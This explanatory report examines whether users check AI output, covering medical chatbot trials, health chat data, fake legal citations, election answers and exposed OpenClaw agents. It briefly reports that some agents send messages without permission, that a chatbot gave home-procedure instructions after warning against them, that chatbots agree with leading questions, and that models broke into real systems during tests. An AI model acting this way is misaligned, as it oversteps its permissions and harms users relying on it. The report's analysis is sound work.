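The models were much weaker at choosing the right level of care than at naming conditions. Working alone, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, compared with fewer than 44.2% for their users, though the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Someone who gave a model every detail and followed its advice exactly would still have chosen wrongly more than four times in ten. The trial's most striking result is the fall in accuracy at naming conditions, from about 95% for the models alone to under 35% for their users, but the fall of about 12 points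 in choosing care is more closely related to actual harm.

### The control group

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.45 to 2.13. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so an odds ratio looks larger than the difference in percentages. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search identified the problem more than 40% of the time, compared with about 35% for chatbot users. The control group also did better at naming the more serious "red flag" conditions.

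Bean and colleagues found no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group in how often participants chose the right level of care. Across all groups, about 43% of choices were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent their problem was. So if these participants would otherwise have searched the web, their care decisions were about as good with a chatbot as they would have been without one. The trial is stronger evidence that chatbots failed to help than that they added danger. It also covered only fairly common conditions, so the results might differ for rare ones.

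### Thirty transcripts

To find out what went wrong, the researchers closely read 30 conversations, one chosen at random for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information needed. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

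One participant with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones. Several others mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another held back a symptom on purpose and later used it to test the chatbot's suggestions.

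Whether these omissions count as naive use depends on what an ordinary person could have done. The participants had a written scenario and could have typed in all of it, but a real patient has no such text. Doctors interview patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms are important, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. An ordinary person could learn a simpler habit, such as saying when the problem began, where it hurts and how badly, and then asking the chatbot what else to include. The trial did not test whether this would help.

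*SymptomAI* (2026), which describes an AI agent for assessing symptoms, attributes the drop in performance with real users largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. The Oxford transcripts support only part of that explanation, because the models also made errors of their own:

- In two conversations the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail.
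- In two others it fixed on a single term that was not central to the scenario ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other).
- In one conversation it recommended calling part of a US phone number and also Australia's emergency number, although all the participants lived in the UK.

In the worst example, two people given the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so the first left out an important fact. But the symptoms they shared can also mean meningitis, which needs urgent treatment too. GPT-4o had enough information to send both people for help, or at least to ask how the headache had started.

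Users could sometimes correct such mistakes. In a scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant guided it to a correct conclusion.

The participants earned £2.25 each for working through imaginary symptoms. Bean and colleagues note that this design leaves out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. Real patients might describe their pain more fully because they can feel it, or less clearly because they are frightened.

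### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

AI developers often cite scores on medical licensing questions as evidence of medical ability. Bean and colleagues took 236 multiple-choice questions about the trial's conditions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing questions, and compared each model's score with its users' results on the matching scenario. The models scored higher than their users in all 30 comparisons for naming conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several comparisons, the model scored above 80% and its users scored below 20%. Model and user scores were largely uncorrelated.

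The exam format explains much of this. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and lists the possible answers, so nobody has to work out what to mention or judge an open-ended reply. The Oxford participants lost information at both of those steps. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a benchmark built on longer consultations, reports that most of the models' apparent accuracy came from exploiting the answer choices.

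Simulated patients can be a poor stand-in for real users, even though they add a conversation to the test. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, with instructions to use lay language and invent no symptoms. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores only weakly predicted how well people would choose care with the same model and scenario, and did not predict how well people would name conditions.

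The simulation does help separate two causes of lost accuracy. Even with a language model as the patient, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell from about 95% to 61%, so part of the problem comes from the conversation itself. The further drop to under 35% appeared only with human patients, so a developer who tested only with simulated ones would have missed it.

This weakness also affects newer benchmarks. In *MedRoundsQA*, resident physicians and AI models questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. The physicians reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, against 27% for the models, and asked roughly 40% fewer questions. This is good evidence that the models were poor interviewers, but little evidence of how a frightened or forgetful person would have answered them.

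### Advice that depends on who is asking

Users leave out more than symptoms. Advice to eat much less may suit one person but endanger someone with an eating disorder. *Safe for Whom?* measured how much such circumstances matter, using questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask. The study based its questions on Reddit posts, with six questions for each of eight themes, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

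People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once with no information about the user and once with the user's profile.

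Answers typically scored 5 ("safe") when rated without a user profile, but the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when rated with the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For users of medium vulnerability, the score fell by about a point for health advice and hardly changed for financial advice. For the least vulnerable users, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6. Testing without user profiles therefore overestimates safety most for highly vulnerable users.

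To test whether users would get better advice by saying more about themselves, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. For highly vulnerable users, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score given without a profile. The results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals ranked as most relevant and the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts for health and 3.75 for finance.

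The method used in *Safe for Whom?* may explain why it found this overlap when people in the Oxford transcripts left out important facts. Its users ranked a ready-made list of 14 facts, and it is easier to recognise a relevant fact on a list than to think of it unprompted. They were also predicting what they would type, and may have predicted wrongly. If recognition explains the difference, many people would give the right facts when asked for them.

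The scores are rough. The researchers did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts, and an AI judge that has a long list of someone's problems can probably find fault with any general answer. Some of the two-point gap may therefore come from harsher marking. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because the effect appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

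### Real health conversations

Both studies used invented cases. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examined what people type without a script. It filtered two large public collections of chatbot conversations down to about 11,000 in which someone was seeking health information, and used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to label the 25,000 user messages. The average message was 24 tokens, or roughly 18 words. 55% of the conversations consisted of one question and one answer, so in those the user never added anything that the first message left out.

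Some short questions, such as "What is a vasectomy?", need no medical history. But Paruchuri and colleagues also found people who asked for a diagnosis or treatment and disclosed important details only later. One user asked how to lower a laboratory value, then mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and needed no action. The researchers give examples but no rate, so their data don't show how often missing context makes an answer worse.

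One study counted leading questions, in which the user proposes a treatment and asks the chatbot to confirm it. "Will this drug work for my condition?" is leading, while "What would be the best drug for my condition?" is not. About 23% of messages seeking treatment advice were leading, and about a third of the conversations that sought such advice contained at least one leading question. These questions are risky because chatbots tend to agree with users.

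Many leading questions are harmless because the proposed treatment is a good one. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of them for inappropriate treatments. One flagged 26 and the other 28, but only 18 were flagged by both. The inappropriate share is 24% if both clinicians must object and 48% if one objection is enough. Using the lower figure, in roughly one in 18 messages seeking treatment advice, the user asked a chatbot to endorse a treatment that both clinicians would have rejected.

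In one case, a parent wanted to do a procedure on a child at home. The chatbot correctly replied that only professionals should do it, then explained how to do it anyway. A more competent user might have stopped at the warning, but the chatbot should not have given the instructions.

Paruchuri and colleagues analysed the users' side of the conversations because many of the chatbots' replies came from outdated models, so their data show how often people ask risky questions but not how often they get bad answers or come to harm. Some users may have been students or researchers, and people who know their conversations will enter a public dataset may say less about their health.

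### Results with newer models

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and developers have since released several generations of better ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. More medical knowledge can do little to help models name conditions, because the 2024 models already did this about 95% of the time when given the facts. Most of the possible improvement there has to come from better conversations. More knowledge could help more with choosing the level of care, which the models often got wrong even when given all the facts.

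No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford comparison with a 2026 model, so it is unknown whether the gap has narrowed. The closest match is a larger Chinese trial, which ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 participants. It compared AI-assisted searches for health information with conventional internet searches, according to its registry entry, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. Veeva's listing of the trial, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, adds that the AI was the Chinese model DeepSeek and that participants made a first guess without help. Researchers could use that guess to tell whether the chatbot improved on what each person already believed, which the Oxford design did not allow. The trial is complete, but its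 results do not seem to have been published.

*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice or seek care came largely from what they said they would do rather than from observing what they did.

Tests without patients give some reason to expect improvement. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gave 32 models clinical scenarios and had them request further information one item at a time. Models that gathered more of the available information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), and newer models did better. A model that asks for missing facts can make up for a user who does not volunteer them. But these models requested items from a case file, which supplies a correct answer whenever there is one, while a patient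 may misunderstand the question or not know the answer.

How a chatbot asks also matters. *CARE-Bench* describes a reply to a dizzy user that mixed self-care tips and emergency warnings with follow-up questions. The user needed to deal with the questions first, but they came at the end, where a dizzy reader could easily miss them.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging because the chatbot interviewed real patients. But the study took place at one hospital, Google's parent company paid for it, and it had no comparison group. The physicians were also there to catch mistakes, which someone using a chatbot at home has to do alone.

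## Whether users check what the system gives them

Users often accept wrong answers from AI systems and tend to overestimate how many of the answers they accept are right. How often they check is less certain, because much checking happens outside the conversation, where researchers can't see it. The clearest record of users failing to check comes from the courts, where opposing parties and judges look up the citations in filings.

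### How an error gets past the user

A person who doesn't understand a subject usually writes about it badly, so readers can often tell that something is wrong, but a language model's wrong answers are about as fluent as its right ones. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews experiments on how this affects readers. In one, with 301 participants, Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised people's confidence in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another, Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer involved. But von Zahn and colleagues found that people could judge their own knowledge better when an explanation made clear where their reasoning differed from the model's.

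Fast answers also make people less likely to check. People normally check their work when a task feels hard, and an instant answer removes that feeling. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this pattern in several studies, especially among novices. The review covered only negative effects, so it can't show how often AI makes people more careful.

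Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because they leave no visible error. The bromide poisoning may be an example, but without the conversation log nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's reply contained a warning. If the man ignored a warning, he failed to check. If there was no warning, he could have caught the omission only by already knowing that sodium bromide is dangerous to eat, or by looking it up elsewhere.

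Checking also takes time, so skipping it is often reasonable. Suppose one answer in 20 contains an error, and a check takes five minutes and catches four errors out of five. On average, the user must then check 25 answers to prevent one error, which takes about two hours. That is worth doing for drug doses but not for dinner recipes. If a better model makes an error in only one answer in 200, preventing one error takes about 21 hours of checking, although the remaining errors may do just as much damage.

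Users also have to guess the error rate, and a run of correct answers is a poor guide to it. A system that is wrong 6% of the time will give 50 correct answers in a row about one time in 20. Most users have not verified their last 50 answers, so they may be counting errors they missed as successes. Automation complacency could develop this way with chatbots. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Koch cites, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking when they used it, and people who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. The survey can't establish whether these attitudes came before the differences in critical thinking.

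### Checking in 9,830 conversations

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looks for signs of checking in real conversations. It uses a list of 24 behaviours that professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company as examples of safe and effective use. Only 11 of these are visible in a chat. The researchers used Claude to mark which of the 11 appeared in each of 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026.

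In about one in eight conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users in these conversations gave more instructions than other users and showed fewer signs of checking what Claude gave them.

| Behaviour | Difference in artifact conversations (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
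| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the result over several turns | +9.7 |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |

With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, none of the three drops is likely to be due to chance. Anthropic suggests that people may treat work as finished because it looks finished. It also offers two less worrying explanations. Factual accuracy may matter less in these tasks, as when someone designs a screen layout, or users may check the result elsewhere by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

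Interviews support the idea that people check output outside the chat. In *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university, 35 of whom used language models. The students described routines for verifying output, and the researchers argue that this work does not appear in chat logs at all. However, graduate students have unusual training in checking sources, and people may describe their habits as more careful than they are.

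Checks outside the conversation explain the drop in fact-checking better than the drop in spotting missing context. A user can look up a date without telling Claude, but someone who notices a gap in a document will often ask Claude to fill it. Users may also find fewer gaps because they stated their goal, format and examples at the start, an explanation Anthropic does not raise. Some outside checks are also weak. Running an app shows whether it works but may not show that it exposes customers' data.

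The index also found that users refined the work in 85.7% of conversations instead of accepting the first response. In those conversations, they were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. The advice is sensible, but the numbers support it only weakly. A longer conversation gives a user more chances to show any behaviour, and questioning an answer makes the conversation longer. Anthropic notes that the relationship is only a correlation.

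The sample probably makes users look more careful than they are. It includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out everyone who read one answer and left. More than half of the health conversations that Paruchuri and colleagues studied ended that way. Anthropic also says its users are probably early adopters already comfortable with AI. The index covers a single week, so it can't show whether people's checking changes as they keep using the system.

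The Fluency Index shows that people express less doubt about polished work, but it does not measure how many errors they miss as a result. A stronger test would plant known errors in the output and count how many users found them by any means.

### False citations in court

The best count of unchecked AI output comes from courts, where a fake citation is easy to prove, the other side has a motive to look for it, and the judge's decision is usually public. These conditions are rare elsewhere. In one of the first cases, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the software developer Simon Willison recalls hoping that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

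Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations. The total rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company that analysed the database. The database therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

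This growth doesn't show that lawyers have become less careful. Many more of them now use AI, and courts and opponents have learned to look for fake citations. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the rise, because better detection should also have turned up many cases from 2023 and 2024. But an old case can enter the database only if the court noticed the fake at the time. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem, or how many fakes lawyers caught before filing, so the error rate could have fallen while the count rose.

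Of the 1,492 American cases, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, argues that people without lawyers depend on free or cheap AI tools because most Americans can't afford legal representation. People representing themselves can look up whether a case exists, but they may not know they need to, and judging whether a real case supports an argument takes legal training.

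Judges have mostly imposed small penalties. Among the 587 American cases involving lawyers, 116 list a professional sanction and 158 list a sum of money, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These sums include both fines and payments towards the other side's legal costs. One New York judge went further, ending a case over false citations and later ordering the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT generated false police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

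Concealment tends to make the penalty worse. A Colorado lawyer who found the problem before a hearing, said nothing to the court and falsely blamed an intern was suspended for a year and a day, of which 90 days took effect. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Courts disagree about whether new rules would help. The Fifth Circuit considered but declined to adopt a rule requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI, while Florida now requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes.

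### What lawyers' mistakes show about expertise

Lawyers have nearly everything they need to catch a fake citation. They know what a real one looks like, can look up a case in a legal database in minutes, and risk their reputation and sometimes their licence if they file a fake one. Their failures are therefore weak evidence that they lack legal knowledge. In 2023 a lawyer might not have known that a chatbot could invent a case, but after hundreds of public decisions about fake citations, ignorance is a much less plausible excuse.

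Commercial legal research tools can make things up even when they search a legal database before answering. A lawyer could reasonably expect them not to, and some lawyers may still think that avoiding ChatGPT is enough. UNC Law Library cites a study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. In *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted using one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

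Other lawyers know the risk and still don't check. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. After learning that quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer filed a correction that removed only the quotation marks and still misdescribed the cases. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty on the lawyer and none on the firm. The cases were real, so finding the error required reading them, not just confirming that they existed.

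One firm's experience can't show whether training works in general, but it makes it harder to argue that lawyers only need more information about AI. Such a mistake still counts as naive use, since any lawyer can read the cited cases.

Errors in medical advice are probably less likely to be caught than false legal citations. If a lawyer misses a false citation, at least two other people, the opposing lawyer and the judge, usually have a chance to catch it. Someone who takes a chatbot's medical advice at home often has nobody else to check it.

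### How well users judge their own results

People decide how much to check partly by judging how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested that judgment with 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. In the first study, 246 participants answered the questions with ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on the same screen. They had to send it at least one prompt per question and could use a button to copy the question into the chat. They rated their confidence after each answer and estimated at the end how many they had got right.

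Participants using AI scored about 13 out of 20 on average, three points better than an earlier group who answered the same questions without it. But they overestimated their scores by four points, believing they had about 17 right. Someone with those results would expect three mistakes when there were seven, so even a conscientious user might stop checking after finding three.

The second study, with 452 participants, added a group without AI and produced the same pattern. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers offered extra pay for accurate self-assessment, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation. In tests without AI, the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves most, which psychologists call the Dunning-Kruger effect, but this difference disappeared with AI. Koch suggests that people judged themselves by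 the quality of the output, which the AI had made similar for everyone.

Participants with higher AI literacy, as measured by technical knowledge and critical appraisal of AI, were more confident but assessed themselves less accurately. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems.

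The literacy measure may also explain part of the result. Fernandes and colleagues used a 31-item questionnaire on which people rate their own abilities, so someone who is generally overconfident would tend to score high on literacy and overestimate their test result. Participants filled it in after the test, so believing they had done well could have raised their ratings further. The finding is good evidence that people who call themselves knowledgeable about AI are not safer judges of their own work, but weaker evidence that learning about AI makes people's judgment worse.

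A more recent experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), found no such overconfidence. Its 704 participants predicted their scores on a six-question test. Those who had used an ordinary AI assistant underestimated their scores by 0.53 points on average, and those who had worked without AI by 0.93. Differences among the experiment's five groups were small enough to be due to chance. Using AI therefore does not automatically lead people to overestimate their performance, and whether it does may depend on the task. The admission test questions are difficult, and a chatbot can argue persuasively for a wrong option.

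Doubting themselves can protect users better than doubting the machine, but it does not always help. Koch also cites work by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their competence relied on AI too little, rejecting advice they should have taken. Users need to be able to tell good answers from bad ones, because general suspicion reduces overreliance but increases disuse.

### Chatbots on voting rules in autumn 2026

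Tests before the US midterm elections of November 2026 found that AI errors had not become rare, at least on questions about voting, so poor checking still matters. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes one of these tests, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them verbatim to seven AI services.

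In an October sample of answers about how to vote, 13.9% stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The rate of wrong or outdated answers was about 10% for ChatGPT, 25% for Copilot and 33% for Claude. Across all the test's questions, including those about candidates, Claude and Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear errors.

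A voter who uses one chatbot has no easy way to learn that another makes about a third as many errors. Even a chatbot that gets one answer in four wrong is right most of the time, so a user may stop checking after a few correct answers. Checking takes little effort, since election offices publish deadlines and polling hours on their websites.

Omissions were more common than false statements in another test. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. In two answers, the chatbot Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. A voter could easily catch that error by looking at any other source, but has less reason to look for a registration requirement that the chatbot never mentioned.

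Chatbots also made errors when given a larger task. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test of more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that appeared to be partly AI-written, so a user who followed the chatbot's link to check the answer could have found the same mistake there.

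None of these tests involved real voters, so they measure how often chatbots make errors, not how often people act on those errors. They also don't directly compare the chatbots' answers with what voters would have found on their own. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy was improving, although answers remained incomplete and inconsistent. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives roughly three quarters of the time. A researcher named Caulfield told NPR that a teacher whose students did that well with an ordinary search engine would be "ecstatic".

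## Giving AI agents access to files, accounts and commands

A voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot can check it before acting. An AI agent may already have acted by the time its user learns of a mistake, and some actions, such as sending a message, cannot be undone. Checking results afterwards therefore protects users less with an agent than with a chatbot, and their safety depends more on what they allow the agent to do.

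The user has to decide which accounts the agent can use, which commands it may run without asking, and who else can reach it over a network. Companies employ system administrators to make these decisions, but someone who installs an agent at home makes them alone, often while clicking through a setup screen.

### OpenClaw in early 2026

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email, runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and OpenClaw a few days later. OpenClaw can run commands, read and write files, manage email and calendars, and install add-ons written by other people (Underhill, 2026, *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to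 the Public Internet*). Anyone who takes over a user's OpenClaw can do the same.

Users manage the agent through a web page. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz explains how that page ended up on the public internet. During setup, users chose whether the page could be opened from the same machine only, from a private network, or from every network the machine was connected to. Many wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cloud server and chose the last option. Online influencers recommended cloud servers even while warning that the agent had "absolutely no guardrails".

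Users who did this met two obstacles. OpenClaw first blocked outside connections to an unencrypted page, but the error message included the name of a setting that would relax the check. It then required a password or token (a secret string that works like a password), but accepted a single letter. Other users avoided the first obstacle by running a second program that made outside connections look local, which could leave the page with no password.

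Versions released under the two earlier names also let users configure the software without authentication, the check on who is connecting. The first release under the name OpenClaw, at the end of January, removed that option and required a password, token or verified private-network identity. This did not protect people who kept old versions. Cruz found that the number of Moltbot installations was still growing after the second name change.

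### Counts of exposed machines

Several security companies that scan the internet for reachable machines counted OpenClaw systems in different ways. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives the number visible on one day. Bitsight added up every distinct installation it saw over 13 days. SecurityScorecard counted both installations and the internet addresses that hosted them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026). CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) repeats a later Censys figure for the end of March, and *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying AI agents, cites a far higher figure for the same time.

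| Date in 2026 | Source | Exposed installations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Bitsight, in Cruz | Almost 1,000 in total |
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight, in Cruz | More than 30,000 in total |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard, in SiliconANGLE | More than 40,000, after an earlier count of 28,663 addresses |
| 31 March | Censys, in CyberDesserts | 63,070 |
| Late March | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 or more |

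The two March figures differ by a factor of about eight. The lower one is more reliable because it counts only machines that answered a probe that day. CyberDesserts says exposure had by then fallen sharply from a peak in February. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster* reports that SecurityScorecard's count passed 135,000 that month. So tens of thousands of people, and possibly far more, put an agent where strangers could find it.

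Strangers who can find an installation can't necessarily control it. Censys notes that most of the installations it saw still required a token. Estimates of how many had serious known flaws vary. SiliconANGLE reports that 63% of observed deployments were exploitable, while SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%.

None of these scans counted victims. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but those breaches may have had nothing to do with OpenClaw. The exposure was still dangerous. MITRE (2026), an American research organisation, reports that a security researcher found hundreds of exposed control pages on 25 January and could read the stored credentials for connected apps. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy online and saw the first probes within minutes.

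### The user's error and the maker's default

Security specialists disagreed about who was to blame. Ullrich (2026), in *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)*, attributed OpenClaw's notoriety to "a stream of security oversights in its design". Cruz put more of the blame on users who clicked through the setup despite explicit warnings. SecurityScorecard said OpenClaw accepted connections from every network by default, whereas Censys said it accepted only local ones.

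Both descriptions of the default can be right. OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, part of the maker's documentation, says that the software accepts only local connections on an ordinary machine, but that inside a container, a packaged environment people often use on rented servers, it accepts connections from any network that can reach it. The documentation describes the software as it is now, but the Censys account from January gives the same default for ordinary machines.

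| Problem | User's part | Maker's part |
|---|---|---|
| Control page open to the internet | Chose the open setting or put the page on a public server | Made local access the default on ordinary machines but not in containers |
| Missing or trivial password | Chose it | Allowed no password until late January, then accepted a single letter |
| Commands run without approval | Kept the default | Chose the default |
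| Known flaws left unfixed | Did not update | Released software with the flaws, then fixed them |

The third row is the clearest example of a maker's choice. In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation said that the agent could run commands without approval by default, and called this "intentional UX" (user experience), "not a vulnerability by itself". It also said that no setup is "perfectly secure" and advised users to start with the smallest access that works. But if a new user left the default unchanged, the agent had much more access than that.

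OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) announced that the software would restrict incoming direct messages by default. Until then, a safe setup depended on users knowing to restrict them.

Under the counterfactual test, many exposed installations count as naive use, since a competent user would have kept the page local or used a private network. An ordinary person can learn not to put an agent on the public internet, but working out how a container handles network connections or securing a rented server is much harder. Steinberger recognised this, writing that "Most non-techies should not install this." The advice was sound, but people still installed the software, and *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of users without the necessary expertise.

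Experts misconfigure systems too. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had connected test environments that were supposed to be simulated to the internet.

OpenClaw's maker has since taken over some of the security work it had left to users. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, setup generates a token, and the software will not start with network access unless the user has configured authentication. It rejects blank passwords, and its security audit warns about short ones. It also refuses many of the disguised outside connections that it once treated as local. OpenClaw's *Security*, a later change to the code, loosened the authentication requirement slightly by restoring "none" as an option, but users must choose it explicitly, and the default is still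 a token.

### What OpenClaw users reported

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined what users and developers reported. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and kept 162 that described a concrete security concern, along with 180 issues from OpenClaw's software repository. These contained 521 weaknesses. The largest group (35.3%) involved access, such as open control pages, weak authentication and agents acting beyond their permissions. Another 18.4% involved exposure of sensitive data.

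Some reports describe agents taking unwanted actions with no attacker involved. One user connected the agent to Discord and Telegram and found that it "started to send messages in my Discord and Instagram" without permission. Another user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and in six hours used about two million tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for.

Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable, and people who post about security are not typical users. The study therefore lists what goes wrong but gives little indication of how often. It also can't fully separate user errors from software faults, because the same category covers both.

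The study also collected 543 suggestions from Reddit users on how to reduce the risk. Limiting the agent's access was the most common, at 27%, while human approval and oversight made up 10%. One user recommended giving the agent its own account credential that only lets it propose changes to code, and a similar limit would have protected Yue's email.

### Accidental sharing in ordinary chat products

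People can also expose personal information without using an agent. In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*). The conversations did not show account names, but several contained details that could help identify the user.

According to Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025), ChatGPT users had to pick a chat to share and then tick a box to let search engines find it. OpenAI at first called the box's labelling "sufficiently clear". It then removed the option, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the option had created "too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things". Some users may have thought they were only making a link for a friend.

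Early reports mentioned about 4,500 exposed chats, according to CPO Magazine, and Fortune (2026) later reported almost 100,000. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so even if each of the 100,000 chats came from a different person, only about one user in 7,000 was affected. Nobody knows how many of these users shared a chat by mistake.
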